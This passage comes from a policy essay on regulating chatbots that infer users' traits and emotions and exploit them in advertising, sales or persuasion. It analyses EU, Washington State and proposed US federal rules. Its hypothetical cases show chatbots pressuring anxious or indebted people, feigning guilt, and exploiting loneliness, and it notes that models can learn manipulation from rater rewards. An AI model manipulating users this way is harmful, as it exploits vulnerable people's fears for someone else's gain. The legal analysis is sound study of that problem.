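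Subliminal techniques work below awareness, like an image flashed too quickly to notice. Users can see what a chatbot writes, so a case against one will usually depend on the words "purposefully manipulative", which the Act doesn't define. In its guidelines, the Commission describes such techniques as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. One of its examples is very close to psychographic targeting: a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities, to the point of causing significant harm. The company need not have planned this, because the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance when the people rating its answers reward them.

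Philosophers disagree about where persuasion stops and manipulation starts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. The Commission leans this way, associating manipulation with covert techniques and treating persuasion as open about its aims, though free to appeal to emotion as well as reason. But most people would also call open guilt-tripping manipulative, as when a man says, "After all I've done for you, you might at least lend me the car."

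Michael Klenk, another philosopher, thinks that manipulators are careless rather than covert. They choose whatever influence works, without caring whether it gives the other person a good reason. This describes software tuned to maximise sales rather well, but it also describes a lot of ordinary advertising. If the law required manipulation to be hidden, a company could defend itself in court by pointing to what it disclosed, whereas if carelessness were enough, the main evidence would be what the company trained its system to maximise.

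The requirement that a person's decision change comes from consumer law. An investigator has to compare what the person did with what she would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe the alternative in a single case, but companies can estimate the difference across many users because they run experiments that compare one wording with another.

The harm must also be significant, and the Act's recitals mention serious effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests. The Commission wants authorities to consider how severe and widespread the harm is, whether it builds up over time, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the victims are.

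Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique. The authority has to show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" and, as under Article 5(1)(a), that it materially distorts behaviour in a way that does significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Anxiety qualifies only if it is severe and lasting enough to be a disability. The Commission's guidelines extend the economic category to temporary troubles such as unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness on the ground that anyone can feel it. A lonely person would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), although loneliness is presumably the most common vulnerability among companion app users.

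Neither ban is likely to affect ordinary advertising. According to the recitals, "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with other laws are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission adds that personalising advertisements to a user's preferences is not inherently manipulative, and that obeying data protection, consumer and platform law reduces the risk of manipulation. For most advertisements, legality therefore still depends on the data rules. The Commission does condemn a system that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

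The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is a larger share of turnover than the GDPR or the DSA allows. Authorities have been able to impose it since August 2025, though many member states were late in naming an authority. No fine or decision under either ban seems to be public. Europe's best-known penalty against a companion chatbot is the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed under the GDPR in 2025 on the company behind Replika.

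### Systems meant to sway votes

A ban that requires significant harm is a poor fit for elections, because a voter whom a chatbot persuades to switch parties loses no money and suffers no harm to their health. The Act deals with electoral influence mainly through its list of high-risk uses, which includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. This category excludes software that only helps to organise a campaign and whose output voters never see.

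High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Some providers of listed systems can avoid these duties by showing that their system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. A party's canvassing chatbot that adapted its pitch to each voter's personality would therefore always be high-risk.

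Whether a system falls into this category depends on the use its provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, marketing and documentation. A general assistant that unintentionally persuades users to support one party is not included, but a party that adapted such an assistant for canvassing would take on the provider's duties. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the Act places minimal obligations on most consumer chatbots.

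The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports. On that timetable, France's presidential election in April 2027 would take place before they apply.

### Unfair selling

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an investigator has to prove much less, and doesn't have to show significant harm. The directive applies to any business dealing with consumers, before, during and after a sale. It bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. It also bans aggressive practices, including "undue influence", in which a trader uses a position of power to pressure someone. An annex lists practices that are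 always unfair.

In 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission discussed a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements. This is a clear case of psychographic targeting. But the directive covers only commerce, so it doesn't apply to a political chatbot, or to an assistant that argues for its own opinion without selling anything (one form of case 4).

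Enforcement has been disappointing. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, points out that deceptive design spread even though existing law often already prohibited it. She adds that making regulators prove unfairness through complex assessments has not protected people well.

The European Commission has responded with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the existing rules on unfair practices, and add new ones for the digital economy. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the law would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. The Commission could itself fine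 companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar ban for online platforms, but the new one would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it wouldn't matter whether a chatbot counts as a platform. A blacklist would name ten designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new law.

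The proposal also makes explicit that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A companion app that manipulated someone into staying for another hour could then break the law without selling them anything.

The definition of a vulnerable consumer would change too. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is much more critical, because exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can detect them. The word "gravity" seems to exclude minor problems such as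 a bad night's sleep.

The Commission's published proposal omits the provision closest to psychographic targeting, a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The preferred option in its impact assessment included that ban, and its 2025 public consultation listed advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states among its concerns (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*, 2025). The published Article 12 bans only advertisements that rely on profiling known minors or on special categories of data. It would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to traders that aren't platforms, which would settle whether those bans apply to chatbots, but an advertiser could still use an adult's neuroticism score to target advertising.

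The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Digital Fairness Act's article on addictive design covers certain AI interactions that encourage compulsive use, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. In the consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off by default.

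### Washington's list of techniques

Legislators in Washington State took a more specific approach in HB 2225, which they passed in March 2026. The law covers companion chatbots for users of all ages, but its rule on manipulation applies only if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or the chatbot is directed at minors. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, quotes the rule, which tells operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law's examples include:

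- prompting the child to come back for emotional support or companionship
- praising her excessively to foster attachment
- imitating a romantic partner
- feigning loneliness or guilt when she tries to leave
- encouraging her to keep things from her parents
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

An investigator can look for most of these in a transcript without having to prove that the child was anxious or would otherwise have logged off. A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, according to BillTrack50, and families can sue. But private claims under that act ordinarily require an injury to business or property, which could be a serious obstacle for a child whose injury is emotional.

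The free-market Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected before the vote that the bill's terms were too vague for companies to follow. The objection is fair for "excessive" praise but much less so for a chatbot pretending to be hurt when a child says goodnight. The bill began as a flat prohibition, and the duty to take reasonable measures came later (Washington State Legislature, *HB 2225*). The change makes sense because nobody can fully predict a chatbot's output, but it shifts the dispute from what the chatbot said to how hard the company tried to prevent it.

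The law is also narrow. It excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and does not require operators to check users' ages, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Its duty concerns emotional relationships, so it would not cover a chatbot that used a girl's insecurity to sell her acne cream unless the sales pitch also exploited her friendship with the chatbot.

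Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act is the nearest European equivalent. Providers of companion and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This is difficult because, as Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, dependency can grow out of exchanges that each look harmless, such as a companion remembering that a child was lonely yesterday and telling her it missed her. Washington's list would cover some of those sentences individually, while the European wording could cover the whole pattern. But providers would then have to predict when attachment turns into dependency.

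| Rule | Must the technique be manipulative? | Must it affect a decision? | Must there be significant harm? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, or subliminal or deceptive | Yes | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Anyone |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, but it must exploit a listed vulnerability | It must materially distort behaviour | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | People with a listed vulnerability |
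| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | It must be unfair, misleading or aggressive | A likely effect is enough | No | Consumers |
| Digital Fairness Act blacklist (proposed) | It must be on the list | No | No | Consumers |
| Washington HB 2225, rule on manipulation | It must be a manipulative engagement technique | No | No | Minors using companion chatbots |

### An anxious customer and an insurance policy

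Suppose a man asks an insurer's chatbot what it would cost to insure his income against illness. He mentions that his father died at 52 and that he has been checking his own pulse. The chatbot quotes €38 a month, and he says no thanks. It asks who would pay the rent if he fell ill on Thursday. He says no again, and it replies that his father probably thought he had time too. He buys the policy. The policy is real and ordinarily priced, and the chatbot has told him nothing false. But his employer provides six months of sick pay, and the chatbot never asked about that.

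Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the transcript is good evidence of the technique, though the insurer would say that it hid nothing. It is harder to prove that the technique changed the customer's decision, but the insurer's experiments might help. Suppose that 9 in 100 worried customers bought from this version of the chatbot, and 4 in 100 bought from a version that stopped when they said no. If the pressure didn't put off anyone who would otherwise have bought, about five of every nine buyers bought because of it.

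The case would probably fail on significant harm, the hardest element to prove here. He is paying €456 a year for insurance that has some value, and people who buy insurance online can usually cancel within 14 days. The outcome might change if the premium made him fall behind on rent, or if the conversation set off panic attacks. Article 5(1)(b) would not help him, because grief and worry are not among the vulnerabilities it lists.

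The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive gives him a better chance. Repeated pressure on a frightened man looks like undue influence, and an authority can consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune. The insurer might reply that nobody at the company knew about his father, but a court would probably reject that defence from a company that chose to sell through a chatbot. Still, selling insurance to someone at a weak moment is not automatically illegal. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered customers unrelated insurance along with their loans. It held that the practice was not always aggressive, but accepted that biases can impair an ordinary consumer's judgement.

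The proposed blacklist would simplify matters. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten designs blacklisted in a leaked draft, and one is putting constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they have already made. An investigator could count the man's refusals without assessing his state of mind. The item on constant pressure would not cover a chatbot that mentioned his father before he had refused anything, though the general ban on manipulation might. The easiest breach to prove may be under insurance law, since EU rules require sellers to establish a customer's needs before the sale, and this seller never asked about sick pay.

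Small purchases change the result. If a companion app persuades a lonely woman to buy a €4 virtual gift thirty times a month, she spends €1,440 a year, more than three times the man's premium. Because the Commission counts cumulative harm, an authority could argue that hers is significant. If the app instead takes €4 once from each of 300,000 people, it earns €1.2 million but does little harm to any of them. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could try adding the losses together, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The corresponding words in Article 5(1)(b) refer only to harm to individuals.

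The size of the purchase matters less under the directive, because influencing even a €4 purchase can be unfair. In Washington, a single request for a gift to keep the friendship going could be enough if the operator knew the user was a child and did nothing to prevent such requests. The clause would not help the adults among the 300,000.

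## Limiting what an inference may be used for

Punishing the insurer under a conduct rule would require an investigator to show that its chatbot manipulated the man who had been checking his own pulse. Under a use limit, the investigator would only have to show that the company used its guess about his fear to sell him a policy. The chatbot could still notice the fear and respond by explaining the policy in plainer words or suggesting that he see a doctor.

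One argument for limiting the use of inferences, instead of banning them, is that a chatbot has to make inferences about its user to answer well. A child and an economist who ask what inflation is need different answers, and neither will say which they are. A chatbot that may not infer despair can't respond to it. It is also hard to see how a company could obey a ban, because the processing that lets a language model understand "the beginners' course is probably safer" also detects the worry behind it. A company has much more control over what its chatbot does with the inference.

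The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is a close precedent in American law. It generally bars employers from asking about genetic information but makes an exception for learning it by accident. A manager who overhears that an employee's mother has Huntington's disease has not broken the law, but she would break it by denying him a promotion because of what she heard. Live inference is a lot like overhearing, since the user reveals the evidence while talking about something else.

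A limit on use applies no matter how a company obtained an inference, so the difficulty is defining the permitted purposes narrowly enough that the company can't justify every use under them.

### The People-First clause, phrase by phrase

The most developed attempt to limit these uses is a model text for legislators that three consumer and privacy groups published in January 2026. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) covers all chatbots and all users, including adults. Under its central clause, a chatbot provider may not use any "classification or designation" of a user's personality or behavioural characteristics, created through profiling, "beyond what is necessary to fulfill an express request" from a user. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), dated 9 July, repeats this clause almost unchanged.

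The federal bill defines profiling as processing "to infer, detect, classify, or designate emotional vulnerability or distinct behavioral characteristics". Processing includes analysis as well as storage, so a company can profile someone without storing any data. Processing a chat log for the user's safety doesn't count as profiling. The definition doesn't mention personality, although the clause that relies on it does. A company that scored users for openness to experience could therefore argue that it had not profiled them under the bill. That argument would be harder to make for neuroticism, which is close to emotional vulnerability.

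The bill doesn't define "express request". In legal usage, "express" means stated, not implied. The woman with the spreadsheet courses expressly asked whether her email read all right. Her remark that the beginners' course was probably safer only implied a request for advice, though any friend would have taken it as one. On a strict reading, then, she made no request about courses for the chatbot to fulfil. On a loose reading, pressing a button marked "Adapt to me" is an express request that covers everything afterwards. The bill sets detailed conditions for "affirmative consent", and says that accepting general terms of use doesn't count, but it sets no conditions for a request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could fill the gap, because the bill lets it write further rules.

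The word "necessary" matters even more. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same word in the GDPR, which lets a company process data without consent where this is necessary to perform a contract. The Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network. Under a test that strict, a chatbot correcting an email for a user who seemed nervous could not adopt a reassuring tone in response, since it could correct the email just as well without one. If "necessary" only means "helpful", a company could defend almost any tailoring as better service.

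The remaining case is a trait that a chatbot acts on but nobody writes down. A company would argue that a classification is a label, and that its model never labelled anyone. The federal wording gives this argument some support, because its definition of profiling covers inferring and detecting, while the clause on use covers only a classification or designation, and courts often presume that different words mean different things. The reply is that a system that treats a user as it treats other anxious people has put her in a class, whatever it stored. Many chatbots also write hidden working notes before they answer. A note reading "user seems insecure, stress the refund" looks very much like a designation, even if the company deletes it a second later. Zweifel-Keegan warned in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's main association, that rules built around "inputs" and "outputs"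 may miss what happens between them.

The model text handles this problem better than the federal bill because it restricts drawing the inference as well as using it. In June, Winters and colleagues revised it to cover only "emotional profiling". The revision drops the word "personality", so it would not cover a score for openness, but it does cover processing that infers an emotional vulnerability, even if the inference is never used.

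| Text | Which traits count | Limit on drawing the inference | Limit on using it | Longest retention of chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill, January 2026 | Personality and behavioural characteristics | Yes | Yes | 10 years |
| Model bill, June 2026 | Emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
| Federal bill, July 2026 | Personality or behavioural characteristics, but profiling means inferring emotional vulnerability or distinct behaviour | No | Yes | 5 years |

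Another clause may affect inferences more than the one about personality. The federal bill forbids providers to use personal data "other than input data" to inform a chatbot's output, unless this is necessary for an express request and the user has given affirmative consent. Input data is what the user provides, and personal data includes inferences. So a chatbot could use a saved note that a user responds well to reassurance the next day only if the user had consented and the note was necessary for an express request. A company would say that an inference made during a conversation only processes what the user typed. If a court agreed, the bill would regulate a chatbot's memory much more tightly than its reactions within one conversation. The clause also has no exception for safety, so it could stop a chatbot from acting on a stored warning that a user had seemed suicidal.

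### Advertising, sale and training

The federal bill would extend Utah's ban on using conversations to choose or customise advertisements from mental health chatbots to all chatbots. The ban would apply even if the user consents, and would cover whatever the user has just typed. It would forbid cases 1 and 2, and also case 3, because a paid message inside an answer is still an advertisement. It would also forbid ordinary contextual advertising, such as an advertisement for a course beside a question about courses.

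The rule has two gaps. It defines an advertisement as something a provider displays in exchange for payment or another benefit from the brand, so a company could still time offers of its own premium plan, as in Utah. It also covers only chat logs. Fairplay, one of the groups that drafted the model, describes the bill in *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) as banning targeted advertising with personal data, but the text would let a provider use a browsing history it had bought to choose advertisements.

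The federal bill would bar providers from selling chat logs. Its definition of a sale has no exception for selling the whole company, unlike Virginia's privacy law, which exempts transfers in a merger or bankruptcy. If the bill had been in force in 2026, the states objecting to the Character.AI auction could have relied on it directly.

Training a model on the chats of known minors would be illegal, and training on adults' chats would require their affirmative consent. Providers could not charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused. These limits matter for psychographic targeting because a model trained on users' reactions can learn which wording works on which sort of person without building a profile of anyone. The consent rule can't fully prevent this, because if a tenth of users agree, the model can learn from them and apply what it learned to everyone else, much as Kogan's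 quiz-takers made it possible to score their friends.

A breach would count as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek penalties for a first offence. Injured users could sue for up to $10,000 for each violation of the data provisions, and a court could award up to five times that amount if the company acted knowingly.

### Its prospects and its critics

Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced the federal bill as H.R. 9619. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Fairplay counted seven states in which legislators had introduced the model bill by July, and EPIC, a privacy group that helped to write it, lists more than 70 endorsing organisations. New Jersey's version, A5607, advanced furthest in the autumn. It keeps the wording on personality and behaviour, and cuts retention of chat logs to two years. A committee approved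 it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reports that one of the members who voted yes had reservations. By mid-November the bill was waiting in a second committee, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

The fullest criticism came in March, when Maryland considered HB 1250, which EPIC (2026) says is based on the model. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the bill would ban even "contextual ad customization" and so undermine the revenue that keeps some chatbots free. It said people who couldn't afford a subscription would lose most. CCIA (2026), another trade association, expected users to face subscriptions, irrelevant advertisements or the loss of some services. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2026) said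 the restriction came "without clear evidence of corresponding harm". All three complained that the bill's definitions differed from those in the state's new privacy law. Maryland had not passed a chatbot law by June.

The objection about contextual advertising is a good one. The harm that people fear comes from inferences about the person, but the bill also bans inferring the subject of the conversation. That could greatly reduce advertising revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Du studied ordinary web advertising and found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out of tracking earned about 52% less. Advertisers in a chatbot might pay less still if they couldn't know the subject.

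Much of the industry's opposition was to provisions unrelated to inferences. In its letters, the industry objected to monthly safety tests, hourly notices and, above all, liability for any injury a chatbot causes, even if its maker was careful. The use limit is bundled with these provisions, so a legislature could reject the limit without disagreeing with it.

### Separating advertisements from answers

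A simpler design separates the system that sells from the system that answers, without limiting inferences. Newspapers have long tried to do this by keeping the advertising department out of the newsroom. Money could influence a chatbot's answers in three ways. The company could put a sponsor's message in the text the model reads before replying. It could train the model to prefer answers that lead to purchases. Or managers could tell the team responsible for answers to favor big customers. An effective separation has to prevent all three, and an engineer can show an auditor that the first has been prevented much more easily than the third.

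Several companies have promised something like this. In its January 2026 advertising plans, OpenAI promised "answer independence", meaning that advertisements would not influence what ChatGPT says. It also said that it would never sell users' data to advertisers and did not optimise for time spent in the product. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no advertisements, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placement that users hadn't asked for, and that it would explain its reasons if it changed this policy. Google puts labelled advertisements inside some of its AI answers, so users depend on the label to tell which parts are advertising.

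The FTC can hold companies to these promises, but a company can withdraw them, and no law requires a competitor to make them. At OpenAI, the system that writes answers is supposed to have no information about the advertisements, but the advertising system reads the conversation. This kind of separation prevents case 3 but does nothing about case 2.

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which Senator Ed Markey introduced in March, would make part of this a legal duty towards users a company knows are minors. A chatbot could not recommend a product to them if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation's weight or credibility. That covers sales commissions as well as paid placements. The bill would also ban all advertising to minors and all profiling of them, and would let a chatbot personalise its answers only with recent data from the current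 session. EPIC reported in August that the Senate Commerce Committee had advanced it. The bill's definition of profiling, unlike the one in the People-First texts, has no exception for safety. Noticing that a teenager is in distress may not amount to classifying her personality, but a cautious company could avoid looking for distress in case it does.

### Advertising by topic only

Under a topic-only rule, an advertisement could depend on what the conversation is about and on nothing else about the person. In practice, the rule's effect depends on how much information passes from the chat to the advertising system. If software reduces each conversation to one entry on a public list of 1,000 topics, such as "spreadsheet courses", and passes on only that entry, the advertising system receives at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information per conversation. The embeddings that OpenAI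 uses, by contrast, can carry traces of tone as well as subject.

Google tried a fixed list of a few hundred topics, with sensitive ones removed, in a Chrome advertising tool that it abandoned in 2025. The tool drew on several weeks of browsing, so the topics still described a person. A rule that let chatbots target advertisements only by topic would have to forbid storing the topics, because a month of them makes a profile. The list would have to name subjects, not kinds of people, because a category such as "courses for nervous beginners" would allow targeting by personality. Everyone who got the same topic would also need an equal chance of seeing each version of an advertisement. Otherwise, a company could still use psychographic targeting to choose which of six spreadsheet advertisements each person saw.

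This addresses much of the industry's complaint about revenue, since search engines earned large sums by matching advertisements to queries before they knew much about the people typing them. Its weakness is that some topics identify people in trouble without a personality score. For example, anyone asking how to stop a repossession is probably frightened.

### A duty of loyalty

The law lets lawyers and doctors learn their clients' weaknesses, but it makes them fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that online companies which invite people's trust and collect their secrets should be treated as "information fiduciaries". Their duties would be narrower than a doctor's, but they could not use what they had learned against the person who told them. He thought this was compatible with the American constitution's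 protection of speech, since courts already accept limits on what professionals may do with clients' information.

In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea into a duty of loyalty that wouldn't depend on the old professional categories. A company could not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. They later proposed more specific duties under it, including ones on personalisation and on influencing users.

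Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and Columbia law professor David Pozen published the best-known critique in 2019. They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who gain when users spend longer on the site and reveal more. A doctor has conflicts of interest too, but she doesn't make nearly all her money from advertisers who want her patients' attention. They thought a vague duty would be hard to enforce and would leave the business model unchanged. They also thought it would give companies a flattering title and lawmakers an excuse not to break them up or restrict targeted advertising directly.

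Balkin replied that directors must keep a company within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. He also intended the duty to change business models, and saw no reason why it should replace competition law. Richards and Hartzog's specific duties partly answer the objection about vagueness. These replies address the objection about shareholders better than the one about enforcement. A company that depends on advertising will interpret "best interests" in its own favor, and users would have to wait for courts to correct it. Senator Brian Schatz has introduced a federal bill with a loyalty duty several times since 2018, but Congress has not passed it.

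A duty of loyalty suits chatbots better than the social networks Balkin and his critics were mostly arguing about, because people explicitly ask chatbots for advice and get recommendations. A loyal chatbot could be kind to a nervous user without an express request. But loyalty helps less when nobody profits, because an assistant that shames that user into the harder course, judging it better for her, has no conflict of interest.

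| Design | Case 1: chats select ads elsewhere | Case 2: ad beside the answer | Case 3: sponsor inside the answer | Case 4: the assistant's own persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal People-First bill | Forbidden | Forbidden, even if chosen by topic | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the guess is a "classification" and its use exceeds the request |
| Separation | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
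| Topic-only advertising | Forbidden | Allowed if chosen by topic alone | Tailoring to the person forbidden | Allowed |
| Duty of loyalty | Depends on harm to the user | Depends on harm to the user | Mostly forbidden | Allowed if it serves the user |

### A model rule, and a man in debt

A short rule could combine the use limit with topic-only advertising and separation:

1. A chatbot provider may use an inference about a user's traits or emotional state only to give the help the user is seeking, or to protect someone's safety.
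2. It may not use the inference to sell anything, to win support for a candidate or cause, or to prolong the conversation.
3. An advertisement may depend only on the user's language and country and on the topic of the current conversation, taken from a public list that a regulator approves. Payment may not affect an answer.
4. A provider uses an inference if its system responds differently to people because they show a trait, whether or not anything records the trait.

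The phrase "the help the user is seeking" covers implied requests, which "express request" may not. The fourth clause is meant to end the argument about classifications, but an outsider would still have to find out how the system responds.

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. He owes $5,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and $3,400 on another at 29%, and he can spare $300 a month. He hasn't told his wife, and he has stopped opening the letters. He asks what to do first.

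The rule lets the chatbot infer that he is ashamed and overwhelmed. The chatbot can then give him one step instead of nine, tell him that plenty of people stop opening the letters, and point him to a non-profit credit counsellor. If he sounds as though he might harm himself, it can say so and give him a crisis line. It can also calculate that the two cards cost him about $182 in interest in the first month, so a $300 payment reduces the debt by only $118. If he makes the minimum payment on the 24% card and puts the rest towards the 29% card, he will clear the debt in about three and a half years and pay more than $4,000 in interest.

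The chatbot may even recommend a loan. If he could borrow the $8,400 at 12% over three years, he would pay $279 a month and about $1,640 in interest, which is far better. But it may not recommend a particular lender's loan in exchange for payment. Nor may it sell him any loan by telling him that nobody at home needs to know, since that uses his shame to make a sale. The company may not keep "hides debt from wife" to choose advertisements in another app, or offer him its premium plan when he seems most frightened. It may offer the plan to everyone who reaches the same usage limit.

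Whether debt belongs on the list of topics is harder to decide. An advertisement for a credit counsellor might help him, but a lender that expects $1,640 in interest can bid far more for the space than a charity can, and a lender charging 36% can bid more again. The regulator would do better to leave debt off the list, much as OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health.

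The rule gives less guidance on his marriage. Suppose the chatbot suggests that he tell his wife, because a repayment plan is easier to keep when both people know about it. That is part of the help he came for. If he refuses and it replies that a man who loved his wife wouldn't lie to her every morning, it is using his guilt to change his mind. It isn't selling anything and may be trying to help him. A regulator would have to argue that he came for advice and not pressure, and a court might well disagree.

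## The case for few new restrictions

The model rule is unclear about the man who hides his debts from his wife. Trade associations, free-speech groups and a fair number of lawyers would take that as a reason not to enact it. They think existing law can deal with chatbot companies that hurt people. They also think special limits on personalisation would suppress speech, make chatbots less useful and burden companies with rules that differ from state to state.

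States and private plaintiffs are already suing over chatbots under existing law. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, under privacy law and its ban on unfair and deceptive practices (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert expects that suit to give other plaintiffs a model whether Florida wins or loses (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank). Private plaintiffs are also using wiretap laws against businesses whose website chatbots record visitors. The law firm Baker Botts counted two such suits filed in 2021 and 30 in 2025 (*AI Chatbot Regulation*, 2026).

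Most of this litigation would not cover psychographic targeting. Wiretap claims apply only when people are recorded without their consent, so a company that asks for consent at sign-up has a good defence. Kentucky's suit is about children's exposure to sexual conduct, exploitation and drugs. Neither theory would help an adult who bought a spreadsheet course because the ad promised that nobody would laugh at her. The claim that existing law suffices would be much stronger if an attorney general won a case over a chatbot that exploited an adult's inferred fears, and weaker if judges dismissed such cases because the company had disclosed the practice.

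### Marketing data as speech

The free-speech argument starts with a 2007 Vermont law on drug marketing. American pharmacies keep records of which doctor prescribed what. Data firms bought these records, removed the patients' names, and sold reports on individual doctors to drug companies, whose representatives used them to decide whom to visit and how to pitch. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers and insurers could still use them.

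The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Vermont had singled out one kind of message (marketing) and one kind of speaker (drug companies), and that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, viewing the law as ordinary business regulation.

Limits on using chatbot inferences closely resemble Vermont's law. They let a company use its guesses about someone's anxiety to explain a policy but not to sell one. A company would argue that these limits, like Vermont's law, single out marketing.

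Advertising gets less protection than political speech. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), courts have usually tested limits on it in four steps:

1. Does the advertisement concern something lawful, and is it not misleading? If it fails here, the state may ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no broader than it needs to be? Later cases ask for a reasonable fit, not a perfect one.

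Kennedy thought Vermont's law failed both this test and stricter ones. The federal People-First bill would have the most trouble at the fourth step, because it forbids even an advertisement for a course beside a question about courses. Utah's ban on tailoring advertisements to what users say should do better because it covers only mental health chatbots. A topic-only rule should also do better.

At the third step, the state must show that the harms it describes are real and that its rule will reduce them to a material degree, as the Court held in 1993. Findings that tailoring adds little to persuasion would therefore help the industry in court, because a state would have trouble justifying limits on a technique that has little effect. A state could avoid some of this difficulty by defending its rule as a privacy protection, because people can have an interest in keeping their fears out of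 an advertising system even if the advertisements don't persuade them.

The privacy defence has a decent record in court. Vermont had let nearly everyone except marketers use the records. Kennedy wrote that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as the federal health privacy rules do, would have been a very different case. In 2016 a federal judge in New York upheld a Michigan law that stopped publishers from disclosing what their customers read. In 2020 a federal judge in Maine refused an industry request to strike down a law requiring internet providers to get consent before using customers' data. A chatbot law that allowed a user's disclosures to be used only for the service she asked for would be closer to these laws than to Vermont's.

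The four-step test covers only commercial speech, not political persuasion. If a state forbade a chatbot to use an inference to win support for a candidate, as the model rule does, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive that standard, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. The EU's data limits on political advertising would be hard to defend in an American court for the same reason.

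### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

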